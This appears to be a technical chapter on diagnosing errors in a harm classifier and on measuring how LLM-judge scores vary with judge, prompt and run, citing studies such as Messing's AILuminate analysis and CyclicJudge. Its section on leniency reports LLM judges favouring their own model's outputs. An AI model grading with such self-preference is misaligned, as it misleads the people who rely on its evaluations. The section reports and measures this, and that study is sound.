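Retraining on samples of different sizes shows how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used this to decide what data to collect. They studied classifiers that make more errors for some groups of people than for others, and matched each part of the decomposition to a remedy. High variance in a group calls for more rows from that group, high noise calls for new kinds of information about its members, and high bias calls for a different model. To predict the value of more rows, they fitted a curve:

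error = *a* *n*^(−*b*) + *d*

Here *n* is the number of training rows, *a* *n*^(−*b*) is the part of the error that shrinks as *n* grows, and *d* is the error that would remain with unlimited rows of the same kind.

Suppose the company trained its classifier on 3,600 chats, and also trains versions on 900 and 14,400:

| Training chats | True error on the test | Part above 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10.9% | 4.0 points |
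| 3,600 | 8.9% | 2.0 points |
| 14,400 | 7.9% | 1.0 point |

The first fourfold increase in training chats lowers the error by 2.0 points and the second by 1.0. If the gains keep halving, further fourfold increases will lower it by 0.5 points, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1.0 point. The error would therefore level off at 6.9%, which is *d*. The part of the error above *d* halves whenever *n* quadruples, so *b* = 0.5. That part is 2.0 points at *n* = 3,600, so *a* = 2.0 × √3,600 = 120 points.

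At 3,600 chats, limited data therefore accounts for 2.0 of the 8.9 points. The other 6.9 come from the model's limits, ambiguity or missing information, and systematic errors in the training labels. The 2.0 points are slightly more than the 1.5 that voting would remove, because a small training set can also lead most versions to the same mistake. Based on the curve, labelling another 10,800 chats would remove 1.0 point, and unlimited labelling after that would remove only 1.0 more.

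These figures are very sensitive to chance. If the version trained on 14,400 chats had made four more mistakes on the 2,000 test chats, *d* would be 7.6%, and with four fewer it would be 5.9%. If the two larger versions disagree on 5% of the chats, the 1.0-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 1 point. The company would need to test on more chats and average several versions at each size before relying on the split.

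The amount of training can also distort the curve. In Khan and Misri's study, every version went through its rows four times, so the version with 143 rows received only 12 weight updates, while the version with all 2,818 rows received 160. Giving the small version about as many updates as the full one raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 76.2%. This gain closed 15% of the gap between them and could have been chance, so the shortage of rows probably explains most of the gap.

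Chen and colleagues gave different advice for two prediction tasks. In a collection of book reviews, only 18% were of books by women, and a model predicted the ratings of those books less accurately. The fitted curves for men and women levelled off at nearly the same error, so they concluded that more reviews of women's books could remove the difference. They also used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and more training data did not seem to help, so they recommended collecting new information, such as laboratory results.

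The flat curve only partly supports that recommendation. It shows that more of the same rows won't help, but the cause may be the model rather than the information. Chen and colleagues used logistic regression on word frequencies, which ignores word order, so a stronger model might have learned more from the same notes.

### Comparing with a stronger model

Measuring bias directly requires the optimal prediction, which nobody knows. In his experiments, Domingos assumed there was no noise, which makes every recorded verdict the optimal prediction. Under this assumption, a harmful chat whose text gives no sign of harm counts as bias if most versions let it pass, even though no model could have caught it. That mattered less to Domingos because he wanted to know how bias changed between settings.

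Comparing the classifier with a stronger model avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a stronger model, trained on the same 3,600 chats with the same inputs, has an average error of 7.9% over several retrainings. Then at least 1.0 percentage point of the original 8.9% comes from the original model, and the company could remove it without collecting new data. Retraining both models also shows whether the improvement comes from lower bias or lower variance.

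Chen and colleagues argue that noise cancels out of such comparisons because it doesn't depend on the model. It cancels exactly for squared error, but only roughly for yes-or-no errors, where it is multiplied by 2*q* − 1, a factor that differs between models.

A simpler model may turn out to be the stronger one. Khan and Misri compared Laya, which has about 395 million parameters, with a logistic regression on fragments of words. When both were trained on 143 rows, Laya was 21.1 points more accurate, but with all 2,818 it was only 0.9 points ahead, which could be chance. On messages in several languages, the simple model scored 78.3% and Laya 74.5%, though the test had only 346 such messages, so part of the difference may be chance. Both models were trained on the same rows and labels, so some of Laya's error on these messages probably came from Laya itself. Khan and Misri suggest that the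 cause is its mostly English pre-training.

A stronger model that brings little improvement is harder to interpret. The original may already be close to the lowest possible error, or the two models may share a weakness. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) shows that small gains are common. Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen datasets. The old method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common category. That can still leave a large difference in errors. On one dataset, the old method achieved 91% of the improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%.

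Hand thought the best published results were probably close to the lowest possible error, but that is an assumption, and direct estimates of the noise also depend on assumptions. Chen and colleagues tried several methods on census data about income. For men, one method gave a range of 10% to 19% for the lowest possible error and another gave 0.1% to 4%, so at least one of these estimates is wrong.

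Wrong training labels make the separation harder still. Suppose 10% of the chats labelled harmful look exactly like ordinary harmless chats. All of them may be labelling mistakes, or half may be mistakes and the other half harmful chats whose text gives no sign of harm. The training data would look the same either way. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that label error rates can't be recovered from noisy labels without further assumptions. Their solution assumes that labelling mistakes depend only on an item's true category, and that a particular formula relates the features to the categories. The company can avoid such assumptions by having experts reread some of the chats, which would reveal the mistakes directly.

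### Random and systematic mistakes in training labels

The damage from wrong training labels depends on which examples they affect. Suppose labellers flip a share *f* of all labels at random, in both directions. A model with unlimited data would then learn a probability of harm of *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*p* instead of the true probability *p*. With 20% flips, a chat that is certainly harmful scores 0.8 and a certainly harmless one scores 0.2, but one with an even chance of harm still scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as it would without the flips.

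With limited data, random label flips increase the model's error because they narrow the gap between harmful and harmless chats. The gap is 0.6 times as wide as before, so the model needs roughly 1 ÷ 0.6², or 2.8, times as many rows to learn the pattern equally well. Random flips therefore mostly raise the part of the learning curve that falls as rows are added.

Random labelling mistakes can change a classifier's verdicts if they are more common in one direction. Suppose labellers miss 40% of harmful chats at random but never flag a harmless one. A classifier trained on their labels would then give a chat with an even chance of being harmful a score of 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would let through some chats that are probably harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix this without relabelling.

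Systematic mistakes are worse, because the labels are wrong in the same way. Suppose experts reread 500 of the company's training chats and find 25 wrong labels, or 5%. Fifteen of them are among the 20 chats that ask about medicine doses, which labellers tend to mark as harmful although the policy allows them. Labels on the other chats are nearly always right, but three-quarters of those on dose questions are wrong, so the model will learn to flag these questions. More labels from the same people would repeat the mistake, which belongs to *d*. The company should therefore sort the wrong labels by kind of chat before deciding whether 5% is acceptable.

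Having several people label each chat reduces the effect of random mistakes. If three labellers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time (0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8). *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that training on all the separate labels can work better than training on the majority vote, especially when mistakes are common or there are few labellers. Neither approach helps if all the labellers misread the policy in the same way.

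Khan and Misri tested both kinds of mistake by corrupting Laya's training labels. An LLM had written all 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items, mostly customer-service messages with questions such as which department should handle them. The same LLM then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and Khan and Misri kept only the items where its answer matched the intended one. With clean labels, Laya's accuracy rose from 69.4% before training to 79.8% with 564 rows, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818.

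For random mistakes, they replaced a share of the labels with other options chosen at random. For "confusable" mistakes, they always replaced a label with the one that versions trained on clean labels most often confused with it, so messages about logging in might all be relabeled as messages about passwords. They left the test labels unchanged.

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Change in points |
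|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | |
| 10% at random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20% at random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40% at random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20% with the confusable option | 79.4% | −7.4 |

Replacing 20% of the labels with the confusable option reduced performance more than twice as much as replacing 20% at random, and nearly as much as replacing 40% at random. Khan and Misri estimate that training on the full set with 20% random mistakes was equivalent to training on about 1,100 clean rows, and with 20% confusable mistakes, about 455. The interval for the 10% result runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so the result does not prove that such mistakes are harmless.

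Each result with corrupted labels comes from a single training run, so the exact drops in performance are uncertain. The confusable labels differ from the random ones in that they all point to one wrong option and that option is plausible. The study didn't include a fixed but implausible wrong option, so it can't show which difference matters more. A harm classifier has only one wrong option for each chat, so the closest equivalent to confusable labels is a mistake that labellers repeat on one kind of chat.

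Khan and Misri had an LLM from another family label the test items to estimate how many of the recorded labels were wrong. The LLM disagreed with the recorded label on 37 of the 1,065 items, or 3.5%. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the rest, so about 15 of its 140 mistakes were on disputed items. Khan and Misri conclude that label disagreement explains 11% of the mistakes.

That share may be too high, because Laya would have made about 5 mistakes on the 37 disputed items even at the 12.2% error rate of the undisputed ones, and the second LLM isn't necessarily right where it disagrees. It may also be too low, because the two LLMs may share errors, which this comparison can't detect. If the training labels were also wrong 3.5% of the time, the corruption experiment suggests a loss of 0.1 points for random mistakes and 1.3 for confusable ones. Wrong labels were therefore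 probably not Laya's main limit.

The learning curve didn't show what the main limit was. The fitted curve levelled off at an accuracy of 99.9%, with an interval from 97.8% to 100%. Khan and Misri say this can't be right, since even the second LLM agreed with the recorded labels only 96.5% of the time. Curves that levelled off at 94%, 96% or 98% fitted the data almost as well. The interval was narrow because its calculation assumed that the curve's formula was correct and included only random variation from the test items and seeds.

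The study also used no human labels, and the same LLM wrote its training rows and test items. Messages that one LLM writes for the same answer tend to resemble each other, so a classifier for real messages would probably need more training rows.

### Missing information, a poor threshold or a weak model

When neither more rows nor better labels would help much, the problem may lie in the threshold, the input or the model. The threshold is the easiest to test because changing it requires no retraining. The higher threshold that the company tried earlier cut the error in traffic by about a third with the same model.

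A threshold is often wrong because the training data has a different proportion of harmful chats than the traffic. Suppose 20% of the company's training chats were harmful and the scores are accurate for that proportion. If 1% of chats in traffic are harmful, the odds that a randomly chosen chat is harmful are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 4, about 25 times lower. A chat in traffic that scores 0.5 therefore has a 3.9% chance of being harmful.

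The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Cooper and colleagues note that if each mistake is weighted by how bad it is, the threshold that minimises the total weight is the weight of a false alarm divided by the sum of the weights of a false alarm and a miss. If missing a harmful chat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag any chat with at least a 10% chance of harm, which in traffic means a score of at least 0.73. The company should check the threshold on chats it didn't use for training or the final test, because a threshold tuned on the test chats will look better than it is.

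If every threshold gives too many misses or too many false alarms, the problem is in the scores. To find out whether the classifier lacks information, the company can show experts only what the classifier receives. Suppose it receives only the last message of each chat. The experts read only that message for the 178 chats the classifier got wrong, mixed with 178 it got right. They misjudge 70 of the first group and 10 of the second, but get nearly all of them right when they read the whole conversation. Missing context then probably explains many of the classifier's mistakes on those 70 chats.

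The company should confirm this by retraining the classifier on whole conversations, because a model may not use the extra context well. It should also check how much text the model can process. Laya, for example, processes at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text) and reserves 192 of them for the question and its options, so it would miss any harm that appears late in a long chat.

The experts judged the other 108 chats correctly from the last message alone, so that message contained enough information. To see whether the model can use it, the company can first check the classifier's verdicts on the chats it was trained on. If the classifier still gets many correctly labelled ones wrong after thorough training, the model is probably too weak. A perfect score is little evidence that the model can use the information, because large neural networks can memorise even random labels.

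A more informative test is to add a few hundred carefully labelled chats of the kind the classifier gets wrong to its training data, then retrain it. If its error on new chats of that kind falls sharply, it lacked examples. If the error hardly changes, but a stronger model trained on the same chats with the same inputs does much better, the original model lacked the capability. The company can't add up the gains from these tests, because a longer input and a stronger model may fix errors on some of the same chats.

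## Measuring how much an LLM grader's scores depend on the judge, the prompt and the run

A company that grades text by prompting an existing LLM usually has no training set to enlarge or relabel. It picks a model as the judge, writes a prompt, and runs each grading once or several times. Another team could reasonably pick a different model or word the prompt differently, and would get a different score for the same text. A small pilot can estimate how much the scores differ and which of these choices affects them most.

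### A crossed pilot

Suppose the invented company also runs a chatbot and wants LLM judges to score how safe its replies are, from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For the pilot, it takes 100 replies, three judge models and three prompts that word the same policy differently. It grades every combination twice, for a total of 1,800 gradings. Statisticians call this design *crossed* because every judge scores every reply under every prompt. If each judge scored different replies, the company could not tell whether a low average came from a strict judge or from unsafe replies.

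The analysis treats each score as a sum. For item *i*, judge *j*, prompt *p* and run *r*:

score = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cₚ + (ab)ᵢⱼ + (ac)ᵢₚ + (bc)ⱼₚ + eᵢⱼₚᵣ

- μ is the average over all the items, judges and prompts of interest.
- aᵢ is how far item *i* lies above or below that average, whoever grades it.
- bⱼ is the judge's general leniency or strictness.
- cₚ is the general effect of a prompt's wording.
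- (ab)ᵢⱼ is a judge's particular view of one item. One judge may object to advice on medicine doses that the others accept.
- (ac)ᵢₚ is a wording's effect on one item. A prompt that mentions weapons may lower the score of a reply about kitchen knives.
- (bc)ⱼₚ is a wording's effect on one judge, such as making it much stricter than it makes the others.
- eᵢⱼₚᵣ is noise, which changes when the same judge grades the same item again under the same prompt.

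The variance of each term is called a *variance component*. The method comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two steps. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the components from data like the company's pilot. A decision study, or D-study, then uses them to predict the precision that any planned number of items, judges, prompts and runs would give.

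Say that the three judges' averages over the 100 replies are 0.847, 0.900 and 0.953. The variance of these averages is 0.0028, but not all of it is due to general strictness. The judges' particular views of 100 replies don't cancel exactly. If those views and the noise have a combined variance of 0.03 per reply, they add 0.03 ÷ 100, or 0.0003, to the variance of the averages. That leaves 0.0025 for general strictness, a standard deviation of 0.05. (This ignores the prompts for simplicity.)

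With only three judges, the pilot can show that judges differ but gives just a rough estimate of how much. If judges' averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.03 to 0.33.

The company grades everything twice to separate a judge's particular view of an item from noise. If two judges disagree once about a reply, they may always disagree about it, or one verdict may have been a fluke. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, running only one trial per combination badly inflated the estimated interaction between models and items, because the estimate included the noise.

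### From the components to a margin of error

With *n* items, *k* judges, *v* prompts and *r* runs of each combination, the variance of the mean score is:

σ²(item)/*n* + σ²(judge)/*k* + σ²(prompt)/*v* + σ²(item × judge)/(*nk*) + σ²(item × prompt)/(*nv*) + σ²(judge × prompt)/(*kv*) + σ²(noise)/(*nkvr*)

Each kind of addition therefore reduces some parts of the variance and not others:

| Adding more | Reduces | Leaves unchanged |
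|---|---|---|
| Items | Item, item × judge, item × prompt, noise | Judge, prompt, judge × prompt |
| Judges | Judge, item × judge, judge × prompt, noise | Item, prompt, item × prompt |
| Prompts | Prompt, item × prompt, judge × prompt, noise | Item, judge, item × judge |
| Runs | Noise | Everything else |

Suppose the item variance is 0.09, the judge variance is 0.0025 as in the pilot, and the other parts are negligible. The usual standard error counts only the items. The full one also counts the choice of judge:

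| Judges | Items | Naive standard error | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.015 | 0.029 |

Using ten times as many items hardly reduces the full figure, while adding three judges nearly halves it. More items also make the naive interval more misleading, because it narrows around one judge's opinion. A naive 95% interval would contain the average that a large pool of judges would give only about 43% of the time with 400 items, and about 15% of the time with 4,000.

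The naive figure is right if the company wants to know only what scores this judge would give to similar replies, because the judge is then fixed and its strictness adds no uncertainty. NIST made the same distinction for test items when it separated accuracy on one benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions.

Comparing two chatbots is easier than scoring one, because a judge that takes 0.05 off every score doesn't change the difference between them. A tendency to favour one of the chatbots still affects that difference. A D-study for a ranking can therefore leave out judges' general strictness, but it has to include the interaction between judges and the systems they grade.

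### Total evaluation error

Solomon Messing applies this approach to LLMs in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and calls it total evaluation error. One test case is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three LLM judges each classified 141 chatbot responses to hazardous requests as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five prompts and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

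Differences in the judges' general strictness account for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and differences in how they view individual responses account for another 16.7%. The judges agreed on most responses and differed mainly over whether a chatbot's refusal was adequate, in the roughly 6% of cases near the boundary.

These percentages depend on the design because they are shares of the variance of an average over 141 responses. An April 2026 draft instead divided the variance of single verdicts. In that analysis, the largest share, 43.9%, came from judges' views of particular responses (the item-by-judge component), while prompt wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each. The two results are compatible because averaging greatly reduces the item-by-judge component but does not reduce differences in judges' general strictness. Measuring variance on a log-odds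 scale raised the draft's 43.9% to 87% but left the components in the same order, so the order is a better guide than the percentages.

Messing also refitted the draft's model leaving out one judge at a time, and the item-by-judge component was among the two largest every time. A single odd judge is therefore probably not why that component is large, but three judges can't represent all the models someone might have used.

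MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, is a useful contrast because it has no judge, only a program that compares each answer with a key. In the April draft, differences between questions made up 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording 0.5%. The best plan was to ask more questions first and add prompts once the 200 available questions ran out, which halved the typical error compared with using a single prompt. Asking each question three times under one prompt brought almost no benefit, although the two repeats made up two-thirds of the cost.

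On MMLU, the share of variance due to the prompt depends heavily on which prompts count as equivalent. The current version of the analysis uses four. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ended before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70% of the variance of the average. Messing excluded the prompt because it failed a requirement about the answer format. Excluding it makes sense for measuring how much wording matters among sound prompts, but some evaluators use flawed prompts, and for them the smaller share understates the variance due to the prompt. A company running its own pilot should decide its criteria for including prompts before it sees any scores.

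Messing tested the intervals on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Three judges scored 4,676 of these matches under five prompts, and the average over all three judges and five prompts served as the true value. With 100 matches, the naive 95% interval from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage. With 2,000, it contained the true value only 78% of the time, while an interval that included judge and prompt variance did so at least 95% of the time. Because the true value came from the judges, the test doesn't show that either interval contains the result people would give.

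Messing found that averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly.

On AILuminate, Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Tripling the judges alone could cut it by at most 42% (1 − 1/√3), so the extra prompts must contribute too. Keeping three judges but using five prompts and eight repetitions would bring only a further 3%, at 120 times the original cost. A company that can't afford nine gradings per item could grade fewer items with more judges, which would lower the standard error by 9% at no extra cost. A pilot can also be fairly small. One of Messing's gave the same broad advice as a run 4.5 times its size.

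Variance across judges and prompts also lets developers inflate a model's score by submitting many variants and publishing only the best result. Meta reportedly did this with 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. For 27 variants and 3,464 votes per model, Messing projects an expected gain of 41 rating points if one LLM judge with one prompt replaced the voters, 10 points with human voting, and 7 points with scores averaged over three judges and five prompts. Collecting more matches reduces the effect of luck in which matches a model gets, but not the advantage of suiting a particular judge.

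Messing states that the method measures reliability, not correctness. Averaging can make scores more correct when judges make different mistakes, but not when they share them. In another test, nine people read 50 responses about state institutions and judged which country each one favoured. Pipelines with one judge, one prompt and one temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, with a range of 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80% and outperformed 73% of the single pipelines. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

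### Repeated runs and single verdicts

Repeating each grading with the same judge does little to reduce the standard error of an average score. Suppose 0.03 of the 0.09 item variance in the example is noise from running each grading only once. Having one judge grade the 400 replies ten times would lower the full standard error from 0.0522 to 0.0516. Having ten judges grade each reply once would also take 4,000 gradings, but would lower it to about 0.02.

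Real judges show the same pattern. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four LLM judges compare ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and repeat the comparisons ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 questions, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. But no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed, and the sets of the top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. The verdict never changed on seven-eighths of the comparisons, and on the rest two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

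Ayyagari also estimated how many of the nine pairs of neighbours in that ranking were too close to separate. Resampling the questions left six pairs unresolved, varying the run left three, and doing both left six. Most of the pairs that the judge's noise left unresolved were already unresolved because of the limited set of questions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2%, and the top three models in its ranking differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Switching from Gemini to another judge changed the ranking more than rerunning Gemini did. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though a length limit that truncated some answers may have affected this. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, the average score was 9.58 with Gemini as the judge and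 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so their stability elsewhere may differ.

For a decision about one item, such as whether to remove a particular post, no other items are available to average out the noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two good answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority, and on 28% of the tasks more than 20% did. (Ayyagari's rates are the chance that two runs disagree, which is almost twice the minority share on a fairly stable item, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.)

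| Runs per task | Chance that their majority matches the 50-run verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | About 90% |
| 11 | About 95% |

If the judge gave the minority verdict in 13.6% of runs on every task, the majority of three runs would match the long-run majority 95% of the time. It takes eleven runs because most of the instability comes from tasks on which the judge is nearly evenly split, where adding runs improves agreement slowly. On a task that splits 60 to 40, the majority of eleven runs matches the long-run majority only 75% of the time. It is therefore cheaper to run every item a few times and repeat only the ones that split. Yagubyan recommends 5 to 10 runs for the screening and 20 to 50 for the borderline items. When an item stays close to even, more runs mainly confirm that the judge's verdict is unstable, and the company should send the item to a person.

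Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average share of runs in the minority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from 20 runs and could shift if the verdicts were almost evenly split. The two judges' majorities also differed on 7 of the 29 tasks, which repeating either judge alone could not have revealed. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on ordinary pairs are probably more stable.

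### Rotating the judges

The company can use several judges without paying to grade each item more than once. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating them. With five judges, the first grades items 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second grades items 2, 7, 12 and so on. Each item gets one grade, so the total cost is the same as with one judge if all the judges cost the same.

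Their model covers *n* test scenarios, *m* generated answers per scenario, and *K* judges drawn from a pool of *T*, each of whom scores every answer. The variance of the average score is:

σ²(scenario)/*n* + σ²(generation)/(*nm*) + σ²(residual)/(*nmK*) + (σ²(judge)/*K*) × (*T* − *K*)/(*T* − 1)

The last term is zero when *K* = *T*, because the whole pool is then used and no judges are chosen at random. Rotation also removes this term, because it gives every judge an equal share of the items.

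Zhu and colleagues estimated the components on the 80 conversations of MT-Bench, with five judges and three tested models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the three, the variances were 1.530 for scenarios, 0.266 for generations, 0.947 for judges and 1.486 for the residual. With one answer per scenario and 80 gradings in total, these imply:

| How the judges are assigned | Standard error (points out of 10) |
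|---|---|
| One judge, picked at random, grades everything | 0.99 |
| A random judge for each item | 0.23 |
| Rotation | 0.20 |

Most of the gain comes simply from using several judges. Rotation improves on random assignment because it guarantees each judge an equal share. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their model, rotation is also at least as precise as having every judge grade the same answers. With five gradings per scenario, however, these two methods differ little for Qwen (0.15 against 0.16 points), because neither reduces the variance between scenarios.

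They claim that rotation "eliminates bias", but this follows from how they define bias. Their model requires the judges' biases to sum to zero over the pool, so a score is unbiased when it equals the pool's average. Suppose the correct average is 7.0 and the five judges in the pool would give 7.5, 7.5, 8.0, 8.0 and 9.0. By this definition, the judges' biases are −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 and +1.0. Rotation would produce 8.0 on average, which is still one point too high. A pool of different judges would have a different "unbiased" score.

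Rotation gives each item a single grade, so it can't show which items the judges disagree about. The company still needs a crossed pilot for that. It should also shuffle the items before rotating the judges, because if every fifth item in the file came from the same topic, one judge would grade all of that topic.

### Leniency, self-preference and length

A judge may be lenient towards one model and strict towards another. Three of Zhu and colleagues' judges were also the models under test, and gave these average scores:

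| Tested model | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

Only the Qwen judge ranked Qwen first, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output. The scores in that column are little evidence for this, because Qwen leads GPT-5.2 by 0.11 points and each score has a margin of error of about 0.16. A weak judge that couldn't tell the three models apart would give similar scores.

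Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to estimate such effects together. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their method is a regression in which each possible influence on a score has its own term:

φ = baseline + grader + tested model + (grader × tested model) + item + (grader × item) + length

Here φ is a position on a continuous scale. The regression divides this scale into scores from 1 to 10 at nine cutpoints estimated from the data, so it doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. The grader term measures leniency, the grader × tested model term can reveal self-preference, and the length term measures whether longer answers get higher scores. An evaluator includes only the terms that the data can support. The same regression estimates the tested models' quality and the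 uncertainty of every term.

The terms are easiest to interpret for a yes-or-no verdict, where φ is the log-odds of a pass. Suppose a judge passes a typical answer 62% of the time, a log-odds of 0.5. If self-preference adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the judge passes an equally good answer from its own model 73% of the time. If each extra 100 words adds another 0.3, making that answer 200 words longer raises the pass rate to 83%.

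Self-preference is hard to isolate because a judge's own model may really be better, so the comparison needs another grader. In the table above, Qwen rates itself 0.11 points above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 rates itself 2.57 points above Qwen. This 2.68-point disagreement can't come from the models' quality, since both judges graded the same models. But these two judges' scores alone can't show which judge is skewed, or whether GPT-5.2 simply uses more of the scale. Llama, a third judge, puts GPT-5.2 ahead of Qwen by 0.42 points. Settling this would take human scores for the same answers.

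Length raises a similar problem, since a longer answer may deserve a higher score for its extra content. A positive length term in the judge's scores is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the length term in human scores of the same answers.

The regression can also help explain why graders disagree. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement between human graders and autograders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after they removed each grader's general leniency from the predicted scores. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences in leniency, which an evaluator could correct by adjusting the scores. If agreement had stayed low, the cause would have been noise or different views of particular answers, which such an adjustment would not fix.

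All their examples use simulated data. They show how the regression works when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence of how large real judges' biases are.

### Checking verdicts against the rubric

The company can also test whether a judge bases its verdict on the criteria in the rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges compare answers from Arena-Hard on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They used a regression to predict each judge's overall verdict from its own five criterion scores:

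overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever version explained more of the variance. They call that share *schematic adherence*, and measuring it requires no human labels.

| Judge | Share of the verdict's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
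| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues take the unexplained share as a sign that judges depart from their rubric, but some of it probably arises because the regression uses one set of weights for all questions. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the kind of question at hand, so a judge that followed it faithfully would look partly inconsistent. Noise also adds to the unexplained share, as do the ties that the analysis records whenever it can't extract a verdict. The large differences between judges under the same prompt are better evidence that some of them use the rubric poorly.

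The criterion scores often failed to measure separate qualities. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so an answer's style score nearly determined its correctness rank. Correlations that high suggest that the judges formed one general impression and repeated it for all five criteria, although good answers may also be good in several ways at once. Asking for each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models.

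A company that finds low adherence can calculate the overall verdict from the criterion scores by a published rule instead of asking the grader for it. It can test whether the criteria are distinct by grading pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as a correct reply and a copy with one factual error. The copy should get a lower correctness score and the same style score.

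## How labelling, sampling and model errors change one another

The invented company has now measured the errors from its labels, its sampling and its models separately, but each can change the size of the others. For example, labels that seem good enough on an enriched test can be nearly useless on a random sample of traffic, and judges can agree with each other because they make the same mistakes.

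### Wrong labels when harm is rare

Suppose the company tests a perfect classifier on a random sample of 10,000 chats from its traffic, 100 of which are harmful. Its labellers recognise all 100 but also mark 1% of the 9,900 harmless chats as harmful, so they label 199 chats as harmful in total. The classifier flags only the 100 that are harmful, so its measured recall is 50%. On the enriched test, which has 400 harmful chats and 1,600 harmless ones, the same labellers would wrongly mark 16 chats as harmful, and measured recall would be 400 ÷ 416, or 96%.

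When labellers miss harm, measured precision falls instead, and enriching the sample can make the drop much larger. Suppose they miss 10% of harmful chats and make no other mistakes. On the enriched test, the perfect classifier flags 40 harmful chats labelled "harmless". There are 1,640 chats with that label, so the classifier seems to raise a false alarm on 2.4% of harmless chats. If the company reweights this result to a prevalence of 1%, it will expect about 241 false alarms for every 100 correct flags.

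| What labellers do | Random sample of traffic | Enriched test | Enriched test, reweighted to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1% of harmless chats as harmful | Recall 50% | Recall 96% | Recall 96% |
| Mark 10% of harmful chats as harmless | Precision 90% | Precision 90% | Precision 29% |

All of these figures should be 100%.

A company would see the first problem as a drop in recall when it moves the classifier from the enriched test to traffic. Recall would also drop if harmful chats were harder to spot in traffic than in the test. To tell these two causes apart, someone has to reread the chats that labellers marked harmful and the classifier passed, and there are only 99 of these among the 10,000. The second problem appears among the apparent false alarms on the enriched test. With a real classifier, the company would also have to audit a sample of the chats on which the classifier and the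 labellers agree, since the classifier may share some of the labellers' mistakes.

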